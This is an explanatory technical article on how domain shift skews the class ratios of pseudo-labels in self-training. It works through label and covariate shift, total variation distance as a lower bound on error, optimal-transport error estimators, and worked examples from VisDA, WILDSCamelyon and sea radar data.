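# How domain shift biases pseudo-labels in self-training

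## Pseudo-labels, domain shift and class ratios

Self-training is a way of training a classifier on unlabelled examples. A model first learns from a labelled set, the source. It then predicts a class for each example in an unlabelled set, the target, and the next round of training uses these predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were true labels. In *Self-Training*, Amini, Feofanov and colleagues count the method among the earliest approaches to learning from labelled and unlabelled data together. It is still in use, and *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes a family of methods that adapt deployed models with labels built from the models' own predictions.

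Domain shift means that the source and target data come from different distributions. When this happens, the model tends to predict some classes more often than they occur in the target and others less often. Class skew is the difference between the predicted and true class ratios, whether or not the true ratios are equal.

*VisDA* (Peng, Usman and colleagues, 2017) introduced VisDA-2017, a standard image benchmark for studying the shift from simulation to reality. Its source domain contains 152,397 renderings of 1,907 three-dimensional models in twelve classes, including car, knife and truck. Its validation target contains 55,388 objects cropped from photographs. Peng and colleagues trained AlexNet, a fairly simple image network, on the renderings. It classified other renderings with 99.9% accuracy, but its accuracy on the photographs averaged only 28% per class. When trained on photographs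 instead, it reached about 87%, so most of the drop did not come from the photographs being harder to classify.

Accuracy also varied widely between classes. AlexNet recognised 64% of the trains and 52% of the cars, but under 4% of the bicycles, people and trucks. Stronger networks have a higher average accuracy but are still uneven. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Safeguarding Mutual Correction in Source-Free Domain Adaptation via Cut Statistics*, list an unadapted model that averages 49%, with 86% on motorcycles, 11% on trucks and 5% on knives. When the model fails to recognise a truck, it labels it as something else, such as a car, a bus or a train, so unequal accuracy can skew the class ratios of the pseudo-labels. Liu, Wang and Long (2021), in *Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation*, found such a bias towards several classes in VisDA pseudo-labels.

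### The self-training loop

The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Train a model on the source examples and their true labels.
2. Run the model on every target example and record the class with the highest score as the pseudo-label.
3. Train a model on both sets together, with true labels for the source and pseudo-labels for the target.
4. Label the target again with the new model, and return to step 3.

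The scores in step 2 need some unpacking. For $K$ classes a network outputs $K$ numbers $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$f(x)_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k}}.$$

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The confidence of a prediction is the largest of these values, here 0.67. The formula does not guarantee that this value equals the probability that the prediction is correct.

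Step 3 minimises a joint loss. With $n_s$ source examples, $n_t$ target examples and model parameters $\theta$, it reads

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n_s}\ell\big(f_\theta(x^s_i),y_i\big)+\frac{\gamma}{n_t}\sum_{j=1}^{n_t}\ell\big(f_\theta(x^t_j),\hat y_j\big),\qquad \hat y_j=\arg\max_c f_{\theta'}(x^t_j)_c .$$

Here $\theta'$ stands for the parameters of the earlier model that produced the pseudo-labels, and it stays fixed while $\theta$ changes. The loss $\ell$ is usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much the pseudo-labels count. Amini and colleagues include this weight and a penalty on model complexity, while Liu and colleagues simply add the two terms.

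The second sum contains no true target label. Suppose a truck has the pseudo-label "car" and the model gives "car" a probability of 0.67. The loss on that image is 0.41, and it approaches zero only as the probability of "car" approaches one. Minimizing the loss therefore trains the model to predict the wrong label, just as it would train the model to predict a correct one.

Versions of the self-training loop differ in whether a wrong label can change. Amini and colleagues describe a general algorithm in which each round labels only part of the target data, often the examples with the most confident predictions, and moves them permanently into the training set. Liu and colleagues describe a teacher-student version in which each new model replaces the previous one as the labeller, so labels can change from round to round. These changes may not improve the labels, and in the worst case the model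 collapses, assigning nearly every input to one or a few classes.

A pseudo-label can be hard, keeping only the class with the highest softmax value, or soft, keeping the whole vector of softmax values. The choice affects class ratios. If 100 images all receive softmax values of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, hard labels put all 100 in the first class, while soft labels spread them as 67, 24 and 9. If those values are correct as probabilities, the soft counts are right on average and the hard counts are far off.

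Calibration is a doubtful assumption under domain shift. A classifier is calibrated when, among the examples to which it gives a probability of 0.67, about 67% belong to the class. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) point out that a classifier cannot in general be calibrated for two samples whose class frequencies differ under label shift.

### Covariate shift and label shift

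The source distribution $p$ and the target distribution $q$ are joint distributions over inputs $x$ and classes $y$. Like any joint distribution, $p$ factors as $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$ or as $p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, and $q$ factors the same way. The two textbook kinds of shift each hold one factor fixed from source to target.

Under **covariate shift** the distribution of inputs changes, $q(x)\neq p(x)$, while the probability of each class given the input stays the same, $q(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)$. Under **label shift** the class frequencies change, $q(y)\neq p(y)$, while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, $q(x\mid y)=p(x\mid y)$. Label shift is also called "prior probability shift" or "target shift".

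Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate label shift with a pneumonia classifier. It is trained on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and by January it flags 5% of patients. An outbreak makes pneumonia more common without changing what it looks like, so $p(x\mid y)$ can stay the same. But a patient with a cough is now more likely to have pneumonia, which violates the covariate shift assumption that $p(y\mid x)$ is fixed. According to Lipton and colleagues, label shift suits problems where the class causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift suits problems where the input causes the class.

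The definition of covariate shift allows class frequencies to change, although the name can suggest that they stay fixed. Suppose crops fail in 90% of dry fields and 20% of wet fields. In a source year half the fields are dry, so 55% of crops fail. In a target year 80% are dry, so 76% fail, although the probability of failure for each kind of field is unchanged. Covariate shift can also leave class frequencies unchanged. González and colleagues give the example of a damaged sensor, which alters the measurements but not how common each class is.

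A shift can meet both definitions at once. If the inputs of two classes never overlap, a change in class frequencies alters $p(x)$ but leaves both $p(y\mid x)$ and $p(x\mid y)$ unchanged. González and colleagues remove the ambiguity by requiring that the inputs within classes also change under covariate shift.

Real shifts more often fit neither definition. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) treats covariate shift and label shift as easy to characterise, and other kinds as harder to describe and handle. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, give the example of COVID-19, where the share of positive cases rose and fell, as in label shift, while treatment, the age of patients and the virus also changed. They propose "relaxed label shift", in which class frequencies may change freely and the inputs within each class may change by a limited amount.

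VisDA clearly violates the label shift assumption, because a rendered car does not look like a photographed one. The class ratios change too. By Peng and colleagues' image counts, cars make up 8.4% of the renderings and 18.8% of the photographs, while knives fall from 9.3% to 3.7%. Covariate shift is harder to reject, since a picture recognisable as a car arguably shows a car in either domain. But assuming covariate shift helps very little here. Renderings and photographs hardly overlap, so the source labels barely constrain what the model predicts on photographs. Guarantees proved for covariate shift generally require the target inputs to lie within the range of the source inputs.

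### From errors to class ratios

One identity connects the model's errors to its predicted class ratios, and it needs no assumption about the kind of shift. Let $\pi_i$ be the true ratio of class $i$ in the target, and let $r_j$ be the predicted ratio of class $j$. Let $C_{ij}$ be the fraction of target examples of true class $i$ that the model predicts as $j$. The numbers $C_{ij}$ form the confusion matrix, and each of its rows sums to one. (Some papers swap rows and columns.)

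Every target example has exactly one true class. The examples predicted as $j$ therefore split into those whose true class is 1, those whose true class is 2, and so on. The part from class $i$ makes up a share $\pi_i C_{ij}$ of the whole target, and adding the parts gives

$$r_j=\sum_{i}\pi_i\,C_{ij}.$$

With two classes, this means the share of predicted positives equals the true positive rate times the share of real positives, plus the false positive rate times the share of real negatives. Lipton and colleagues trace the relation to epidemiology in the 1960s. It also holds for soft labels if the matrix is soft too. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) defines the soft matrix by replacing the winning class with a random draw from the model's predicted probabilities.

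Now subtract the true ratio. Since row $j$ sums to one, $\pi_j$ equals $\pi_jC_{jj}$ plus the share of class $j$ that the model puts elsewhere. The correctly classified part $\pi_jC_{jj}$ cancels, which leaves

$$r_j-\pi_j=\underbrace{\sum_{i\neq j}\pi_iC_{ij}}_{\text{inflow}}-\underbrace{\pi_j\,(1-C_{jj})}_{\text{outflow}}.$$

A classifier over-predicts a class when it wrongly puts more examples into that class than it wrongly leaves out. Each error adds one example to one class's predicted count and removes one from another's, so the differences between predicted and true counts sum to zero across classes.

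Classifiers with the same accuracy can skew the class ratios by different amounts. For example, two classifiers might label 500 photographs of cars, 300 of buses and 200 of trucks. One makes *circular* errors, mistaking 60 cars for buses, 60 buses for trucks and 60 trucks for cars. The other makes *one-way* errors, labelling every car correctly but mistaking 60 buses and 120 trucks for cars. Both make 180 errors in 1,000 photographs, so both are 82% accurate.

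| | Cars | Buses | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Circular errors: inflow / outflow | 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 |
| Circular errors: predicted count | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| One-way errors: inflow / outflow | 180 / 0 | 0 / 60 | 0 / 120 |
| One-way errors: predicted count | 680 | 240 | 80 |

The circular errors cancel exactly and leave the class ratios correct, so correct ratios don't prove that the pseudo-labels are correct. The one-way errors raise one class from 50% of the target data to 68% of the pseudo-labels and cut trucks from 20% to 8%.

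### Where each shift enters the identity

Label shift changes the true class ratios $\pi_i$ but not the confusion matrix, as Lipton and colleagues prove. A fixed classifier's output depends on the true class only through the input, so if the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, the distribution of predictions within each class does too.

That does not protect the predicted ratios. Keep the classifier with circular errors, whose matrix is

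$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0.88&0.12&0\\0&0.80&0.20\\0.30&0&0.70\end{pmatrix},$$

and let the target hold 20% cars, 30% buses and 50% trucks. The predicted share of cars is $0.2\times0.88+0.5\times0.30=0.326$, well above the true 0.2. Buses come out at 0.264 and trucks at 0.41, both too low. The errors used to cancel because each class lost as many examples as it gained, and with this matrix only the ratios 50:30:20 have that property.

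A change of inputs within the classes affects the other factor, the confusion matrix. Suppose the true ratios stay at 50:30:20, but the new photographs show trucks and buses from angles that make them resemble cars. The confusion matrix can then change from the circular pattern to the one-way pattern, which produces skew even though no class has become more or less common. Something similar seems to happen on VisDA. *Balanced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that VisDA's class frequencies differ far less severely than those in image segmentation, and attributes the strong class bias to some classes transferring worse than others.

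Covariate shift can change both factors at once. In the crop example, a classifier that picks the likelier outcome predicts failure for every dry field. Although the classifier and $p(y\mid x)$ stay the same, the share of failures it catches rises from 82% in the source year to 95% in the target year, and its false positive rate rises from 11% to 33%. Its predicted failure rate goes from 5 points too low to 4 points too high.

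Without target labels, we can observe only $r$ directly, by counting pseudo-labels. Under label shift, we can estimate the missing matrix from a labelled source sample and, if it is invertible, solve the identity as a set of linear equations for the true ratios. Recent estimators such as the one in *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) still start from those equations. Once the inputs within classes change, the source matrix no longer describes how the classifier labels the target. Pseudo-labels of 68% cars, 24% buses and 8% trucks could come from the one-way classifier on a 50:30:20 target or from a perfect classifier on a 68:24:8 target.

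## Measuring the gap between predicted and true class ratios

Benchmarks such as VisDA include true labels for the target images. Researchers withhold these labels during training and use them afterwards to check the model's predictions, so we know both the predicted and the true class ratios. Comparing the ratios for VisDA's twelve classes gives twelve differences, which total variation distance combines into one number.

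### Total variation distance

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class ratios:

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(r,\pi)=\frac12\sum_j|r_j-\pi_j|.$$

The classifier with one-way errors in the previous section labels a target of 50% cars, 30% buses and 20% trucks as 68% cars, 24% buses and 8% trucks. The differences are 18, 6 and 12 percentage points. They add up to 36 points, and the distance is half of that, or 0.18.

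The factor of one half avoids double counting, because every surplus label in one class is a missing label in another. After halving, the distance is the smallest share of pseudo-labels that would have to change for the class ratios to come out right. In the example, it would be enough to relabel 60 of the 1,000 photographs from "car" to "bus" and 120 from "car" to "truck". We can also compute the distance by subtracting the overlap between the two sets of ratios from one:

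$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(r,\pi)=1-\sum_j\min(r_j,\pi_j)=1-(0.50+0.24+0.08)=0.18.$$

A distance of zero means the ratios agree. If a model collapses and assigns every input to class $j$, the distance is $1-\pi_j$, or 0.92 with twelve equally common classes.

Rare classes have little effect on the distance. Suppose 1% of the target images show knives, and a model labels every knife as a car but gets everything else right. The distance is only 0.01, even though no pseudo-label is "knife". So it helps to look at the ratio of each class as well.

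### A lower bound on the error rate

The total variation distance can never exceed the share of pseudo-labels that are wrong. The proof uses the inflow and outflow of each class. Let $U$ be the set of under-predicted classes, those with $r_j<\pi_j$. Surpluses and deficits balance, so the distance equals the total deficit of the classes in $U$, and the deficit of each class is its outflow minus its inflow:

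$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(r,\pi)=\sum_{j\in U}(\pi_j-r_j)=\sum_{j\in U}(\text{outflow}_j-\text{inflow}_j)\;\le\;\sum_{j\in U}\text{outflow}_j\;\le\;\sum_{j}\text{outflow}_j .$$

The first inequality drops the inflows, which cannot be negative. The second adds the outflows of the remaining classes. The last sum is the error rate, because every wrongly labelled example flows out of exactly one class. So if the distance is 0.18, at least 18% of the pseudo-labels must be wrong. Liu and colleagues give a similar proof of the bound.

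The bound is exact for the one-way classifier, since its error rate is also 18%. Usually some errors cancel, so the error rate is higher than the bound. For example, on a target of 20% cars, 30% buses and 50% trucks, the classifier with circular errors predicted 32.6% cars, 26.4% buses and 41% trucks. The distance is 0.126, but 23.4% of its labels are wrong.

Pseudo-labels can be wrong even when the distance is zero, as the circular errors on the 50:30:20 target showed. Liu and colleagues give a more extreme example, a classifier that guesses at random between two equally common classes. Its predicted ratios are right on average, but half its labels are wrong. If a classifier swaps the two classes, every label is wrong and the distance is still zero. A small distance is therefore only weak evidence that the pseudo-labels are good, although a large one proves that they are bad.

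### Separating the two causes on VisDA

In the original VisDA data, both the images and the class frequencies differ between source and target, so any skew could come from either. In 2021 Liu and colleagues resampled the dataset to separate the two. In each of three settings, they trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the labelled source until it converged, and used it to label a target with 1,000 photographs of each of the twelve classes.

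| Labelled source | Unlabelled target | Predicted class ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 photographs per class | 1,000 other photographs per class | Almost identical to the true ratios |
| 1,000 renderings per class | 1,000 photographs per class | Clearly different; classes 2, 7, 8 and 12 rarely predicted |
| Photographs, from 1,800 in the first class down to 154 in the last | 1,000 photographs per class | Clearly different |

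The first setting, which has no domain shift, is the control. Any errors the network made there nearly cancelled out in the class counts, so neither the network nor the twelve classes produce much skew by themselves.

In the second setting, which Liu and colleagues call covariate shift, the source and target have the same class frequencies, so the skew must come from the change in the images. The four classes that the model rarely predicted make up a third of the target. If it had never predicted them, the distance would have been at least 0.33, and at least a third of the pseudo-labels would have been wrong.

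The third setting uses photographs on both sides and changes only the class frequencies. Each source class is about a fifth smaller than the one before, so the first class makes up 21% of the source and the last under 2%, while each class makes up 8.3% of the target. The distance between the source and target ratios is therefore 0.31 before the model makes any prediction. But the network had only 154 training examples of the last class, compared with 1,000 in the control, so some of its errors may come from a lack of training data rather than from the mismatch in frequencies.

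Either change was enough to skew the pseudo-labels in the experiment. The results don't show which has the larger effect, because Liu and colleagues chose the size of each shift and plot the ratios as bars without giving a distance for each setting. They do give a distance for the original VisDA data, 0.26, and track it during self-training.

They found similar skew on Office-Home, a dataset of about 15,500 images in 65 object classes and four domains: art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs. They plotted the class ratios for five pairs of domains, such as art to clip art, without resampling. The models again assigned nearly all examples of several classes to other classes. Because Office-Home's class frequencies also vary between domains, the plots can't show how much of the skew comes from that variation and how much from the change in image style.

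### Pseudo-label shift

The same distance, which expresses class skew as one number, also appears in research on estimating how often a deployed classifier is wrong when the new data is unlabelled. In *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) call the distance between the target's predicted and true class ratios "pseudo-label shift".

Their definition uses optimal transport, which treats a distribution as mass that can be rearranged into another distribution. Each rearrangement has a total, found by multiplying each amount of mass by the distance it moves and adding the results. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total. Lu and colleagues apply this to labels by writing each one as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position of its class and 0 elsewhere. They define the distance between two vectors as the largest difference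 between them in any position. The distance from "car", $(1,0,0)$, to "truck", $(0,0,1)$, is therefore 1, as it is between any two different classes, and the distance from a label to itself is 0.

The cheapest plan leaves as much mass in place as it can. In class $j$ that is $\min(r_j,\pi_j)$. The rest has to move, at a cost of 1 per unit, so the Wasserstein distance is

$$W(r,\pi)=1-\sum_j\min(r_j,\pi_j)=d_{\mathrm{TV}}(r,\pi).$$

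This also gives a shorter proof of the error bound. One possible plan changes each example's pseudo-label to its true label. The fraction of labels it changes is the error rate, so the plan that changes the fewest labels cannot change a larger fraction.

For one-hot labels, the Wasserstein distance gives no more information than total variation. It is useful because it can also compare labels with softmax vectors such as $(0.67, 0.24, 0.09)$, which lie between the one-hot vectors. Lu and colleagues use this comparison to explain why a common estimate of the error rate fails.

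### Why average confidence misses the skew

The simplest way to estimate a classifier's error rate without labels is to subtract its average confidence from one. If the average confidence is 0.95, the estimated error rate is 5%. This works if the classifier is calibrated on the target domain, but domain shift makes that doubtful.

Lu and colleagues prove that this estimate equals the Wasserstein distance between the model's softmax vectors and its own pseudo-labels, and that no other set of labels is closer to those vectors. The estimate is therefore the lowest of its kind, and it does not use the true class ratios. If the one-way classifier gives every photograph a confidence of 0.95, the estimated error rate is 5%, although the skew alone implies that at least 18% of the labels are wrong.

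Lu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and tested them on copies of the test images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and altered brightness, at five levels of severity. For each corrupted set, they compared the pseudo-label shift with the gap between the estimated and true error rates, which they use as their measure of miscalibration. The two were closely correlated. The same was true when they estimated the error rate from how often two separately trained models disagree.

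Part of this correlation follows from the error bound. A large skew forces the true error rate to be high, so any low estimate of it must be far off. The bound does not explain why the models remain confident as their predictions become skewed, and Lu and colleagues describe the link as an empirical finding without a theoretical explanation.

### Substituting the source ratios

A better estimate would compare the softmax vectors with labels in the true target ratios. Since those are unknown, Lu and colleagues assume that the target has roughly the same class ratios as the source. Their estimator, Confidence Optimal Transport (COT), has three steps:

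1. Run the model on $n$ target examples and keep the softmax vectors.
2. Take $n$ one-hot labels in the source ratios.
3. Match each vector to one label so that the total cost is as small as possible, and report the average cost as the estimated error rate.

Suppose the one-way classifier's softmax vectors each assign 0.95 to the predicted class and 0.025 to each of the other two, and the source ratios are 50:30:20. Of 1,000 vectors, 820 can be matched to a label of their predicted class, each at a distance of 0.05. The other 180 are surplus car predictions that must be matched to bus or truck labels, each at a distance of 0.975. The average distance is 0.217, so COT estimates an error rate of about 22%. The true rate is 18%, and the estimate from average confidence is 5%.

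With the same numbers, COT underestimates the error rate if the errors on a 50:30:20 target are circular. The predicted ratios are then correct, so COT matches every vector to a label of its predicted class. It estimates an error rate of 5%, as average confidence does, although the true rate is again 18%. COT overestimates the error rate if the target really contains 68% cars, 24% buses and 8% trucks and the classifier labels all of them correctly. It still estimates 22%, because it treats the real change in class frequencies as error.

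If the source and target ratios are equal, the COT estimate is never below half the pseudo-label shift. The half arises because a softmax vector whose largest value is in one class is always at least 0.5 away from the label of any other class. If the ratios differ, the guarantee weakens by the distance between them:

$$\text{COT estimate}\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(r,\pi)-d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi^{s},\pi),$$

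where $\pi^s$ stands for the source ratios. In the third VisDA setting, where the last term is 0.31, the right-hand side would be positive only if the skew exceeded 0.61.

Lu and colleagues also tested COTT, a variant that uses a threshold. They choose the threshold on labelled source data so that the share of matches with a higher cost equals the known error rate. They then estimate the target error rate as the share of target matches with costs above that threshold. Using a threshold limits the influence of a few extreme costs. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true error rates, in percentage points, for some of their tests.

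| Test data | Average confidence | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 9.1 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 10.8 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 10.3 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 31.4 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| CivilComments (text) | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

Average confidence did poorly even though all the models had first been calibrated on source data. Nonliving-26 tests models on subtypes of each class that were missing from training, and even the best of the three estimates was off by more than 10 points there. On CivilComments, where the class ratios differ between source and target, COTT overestimated the error rate and did worse than average confidence.

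Lu and colleagues also tested the effect of slightly changing the target ratios at random. On corrupted CIFAR-10, the gap grew from 2.2 to 2.8 points for COT and from 1.7 to 4.0 for COTT, while average confidence was still off by 8.7. Small violations of the assumption therefore do some harm but need not cancel the benefit.

### A test on sea radar

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) applies the same approach to radar, using recordings from a coastal radar at Yantai, China. A neural network classified each echo as either a target, such as a ship or buoy, or clutter, meaning reflections from the sea surface. Clutter changes with the waves, so a detector trained on data from one hour may perform badly in another.

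The data are 71 recordings, each about 65 seconds long, made hourly over three days in seas of varying roughness. Zang and colleagues chose two recordings from each of four sea states and trained a separate detector on each recording. They tested each of the eight detectors on the other 70 recordings, which gave 560 estimates to compare with the true error rates. Their estimators, POT and TPOT, use the same calculations as COT and COTT.

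Most recordings may have low error rates, and a plain average would then hide failures on the difficult ones. Zang and colleagues therefore grouped the recordings by true error rate, averaged the gap between estimated and true rates within each group, and gave every group equal weight. By this measure, in percentage points, the results were:

| Number of classes | Average confidence | Best confidence-based method | POT | TPOT |
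|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.2 | 27.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 35.8 | 28.8 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 37.0 | 29.1 | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 38.3 | 31.4 | 9.5 | 6.2 |

As on CIFAR, the gap for average confidence grew with the pseudo-label shift. The gap for POT showed no such trend and mostly stayed below 10 points. Many estimates from average confidence were less than half the pseudo-label shift, which is the smallest error rate that the skew allows.

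These margins are much larger than most in the 2023 tests, but they depend on the same assumption. Zang and colleagues use the class ratios in the training recording as the target ratios, reasoning that the clutter changes while the mix of targets stays roughly the same. POT and TPOT therefore use information that the confidence-based methods do not, and they benefit from it to the extent that it is correct. The study supports using source ratios where there is good reason to expect them to persist, but it provides little evidence about target data whose class frequencies have changed. Zang and colleagues also acknowledge that their estimators can miss errors that preserve the class proportions, such as a consistent swap of two classes.

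### What remains unknown without target labels

None of these distances can be computed from unlabelled data alone. Total variation distance and pseudo-label shift both require the true target ratios, and COT replaces them with an assumption. Collecting more unlabelled examples improves the estimate of the input distribution but doesn't show which labels are correct. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains why for classifiers that output a set of possible classes for each input. Two targets can have the same inputs but different labels, and any method that uses only the inputs must treat them alike. The same argument applies to class ratios. It doesn't rule out methods that assume a link between source and target, such as covariate shift or label shift.

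A weaker assumption than equal ratios can still be useful. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the skew must lie within a range:

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(r,\pi^s)-d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi^s,\pi)\;\le\; d_{\mathrm{TV}}(r,\pi)\;\le\; d_{\mathrm{TV}}(r,\pi^s)+d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi^s,\pi).$$

We can compute the distance between the predicted ratios and the source ratios without target labels. Suppose it is 0.18, and we have reason to believe the true target ratios are within 0.05 of the source ratios. The gap between the predicted and true target ratios is then between 0.13 and 0.23, so at least 13% of the pseudo-labels are wrong. If the true ratios could have moved by 0.18 or more, the lower limit falls to zero and the pseudo-labels might all be correct.

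Another option is to estimate the target class ratios from the model's predictions. However, *Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer* (2026) found that three standard estimators gave only 29% to 43% of the improvement that the true ratios gave on Office-Home.

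## How changes in the inputs skew the predicted classes

When Liu and colleagues gave VisDA's renderings and photographs the same class frequencies, the predicted class ratios were still clearly wrong, so the change in the images was enough to cause the skew. To see how this happens, it helps to split a neural network into two parts. The feature extractor $\phi$ turns an image $x$ into a long list of numbers, its feature vector. The classifier then computes a score for each class from that vector. It is usually a single linear layer with a weight vector $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each class $k$:

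$$z_k=w_k\cdot\phi(x)+b_k.$$

Training on the source data groups images of the same class into a cluster in feature space. It also places a decision boundary between the clusters, where two classes tie for the highest score. Target images can have different features, but the boundary stays where source training placed it. If a cluster shifts across the boundary, the model labels its images as the class on the other side.

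### Drifting clusters and a fixed boundary

A one-dimensional feature space is enough to show the effect. Suppose two classes, A and B, are equally common. In the source domain, their features follow normal distributions with means of −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The model places its boundary at 0 and labels everything to the left as A. The table shows what happens when only the means move.

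| Target features | Mean of A | Mean of B | A labelled as B | B labelled as A | Error rate | Share labelled A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as source | −2 | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50.0% |
| Both clusters drift left | −3.5 | 0.5 | 0.0% | 30.9% | 15.4% | 65.4% |
| Only B drifts left | −2 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 30.9% | 16.6% | 64.3% |
| Clusters drift towards each other | −0.5 | 0.5 | 30.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% | 50.0% |

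When both clusters drift left, they remain as far apart as before, so moving the boundary to −1.5 would restore the original accuracy. The skew comes entirely from the misplaced boundary. When the clusters drift towards each other, they overlap heavily and the error rate is twice as high, but there is no skew because the errors cancel.

With many classes, drift can favour one class over all the others. Suppose the shift adds the same vector $\delta$ to every feature vector. The score of class $k$ then changes by $w_k\cdot\delta$, whatever the image shows, so each class gets a fixed bonus or penalty. An image that the model used to label $j$ gets a higher score for $k$ than for $j$ if

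$$(w_k-w_j)\cdot\delta \;>\; z_j-z_k,$$

where the scores on the right are those before the shift. For example, if the model gave an image a probability of 0.90 for "bus" and 0.01 for "car", the difference in scores was $\ln 90$, or 4.5. A relative bonus of 5 for "car" would reverse their order. A class with a large bonus can take images from many other classes at once. Real shifts move different images by different amounts, but any movement that the images share has this effect.

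A model can remain confident as its predictions become skewed, probably because confidence in a linear classifier depends on how far a feature vector lies from the boundaries, not on how close it lies to the source examples. An image whose features shift far into the wrong region therefore gets a wrong label with high confidence.

### Tissue slides and fog

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, measured predicted class ratios before and after test-time adaptation. The ratios before adaptation show the skew that the shift itself causes.

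One of their datasets, WILDSCamelyon, contains 455,954 small image patches from slides of lymph nodes, to which breast cancer can spread. The model classifies each patch as tumour or normal. The slides come from five hospitals that use different stains, scanners and laboratory procedures. The two classes are about equally common at each hospital, so a change in class frequencies cannot explain a large skew in the predictions. Nielen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on patches from hospital 2 and tested it on patches from other hospitals.

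They also tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The test images came from ImageNet-C, which adds artificial corruptions such as noise and fog to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. The table compares the true and predicted ratios of one class in each of four tests.

| Source and target | Class | True ratio | Predicted ratio before adaptation |
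|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 2 to hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% |
| Hospital 2 to hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet to noise, level 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| ImageNet to fog, level 5 | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% |

With two classes, the total variation distance is the absolute difference in either class's proportion. It is 0.13 for hospital 4 and 0.354 for hospital 5, so at least 35% of the labels for hospital 5 were wrong.

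The model must have missed at least 70% of the tumour patches from hospital 5. Tumour patches made up 50.4% of the data, but the model labelled only 15.0% of all patches as tumour. Even if it labelled every normal patch correctly, it must have labelled tumour patches amounting to 35.4% of the data as normal. If it also mislabelled some normal patches as tumour, it missed even more. For instance, if it mislabelled a tenth of the normal patches, it must have missed 80% of the tumour patches.

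The fog test used about 10,000 images, of which about 20 showed geysers. The model labelled roughly 2,550 images as geysers, so at least a quarter of its labels were wrong. Nielen and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation, which they did not test, that fog makes photographs resemble pictures of geysers. This fits the idea of a shared drift, since fog adds a similar haze to every scene.

Corruption does not always cause a large skew. Under noise, "Christmas stocking" received only 0.2% of the labels, twice its true share, and the median share of the other 999 classes matched the true 0.1%. Because the noise was at level 3 and the fog at level 5, we can't tell whether the type of corruption or its severity made the difference.

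The evidence for the drift itself is less direct. Nielen and colleagues plotted the hospital features with UMAP, a method that reduces many dimensions to two while keeping neighbouring points together where possible. In their example of a severe failure, more than half of the tumour patches lie in the region that the model labels as normal. But UMAP does not preserve distances, and the regions in the plot come from a separate classifier fitted to the two-dimensional points. The plot is consistent with clusters crossing a fixed boundary, but it can't show how far they moved. The class ratios also can't show whether only the tumour cluster moved or both clusters moved together, because these two kinds of drift gave nearly the same ratios in the one-dimensional example.

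### A feature that stops being informative

A classifier can also fail because it relies on a feature that predicted the class in the source domain but does not in the target. Liu and colleagues built a small example in which every step can be calculated.

Each input has $d$ coordinates, and each coordinate is −1, 0 or 1. In both domains the true label is

$$y=x_1^2-x_2^2.$$

The label is therefore 1 if only $x_1$ is nonzero, −1 if only $x_2$ is nonzero, and 0 if both or neither are. The other coordinates are copies of $x_2$ in the source and of $x_1$ in the target, each with a random sign.

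Since $x_3^2=x_2^2$ throughout the source, a classifier that computes $x_1^2-x_3^2$ makes no mistakes there, and the source labels are no basis for preferring the correct rule. The two rules disagree only on target inputs, as these three-coordinate examples show.

| Domain | Input | True label | Prediction from $x_1^2-x_2^2$ | Prediction from $x_1^2-x_3^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
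| Source | (0, 1, 1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Target | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Target | (0, 1, 0) | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The second rule's output forms three clusters in the source, at −1, 0 and 1. In the target, $x_3^2$ always equals $x_1^2$, so the rule predicts 0 for every input.

The coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, and in the target each is nonzero half the time. The true ratios of the labels −1, 0 and 1 are therefore 25%, 50% and 25%, while the predicted ratios are 0%, 100% and 0%. The total variation distance is

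$$\tfrac12\,(0.25+0.50+0.25)=0.5.$$

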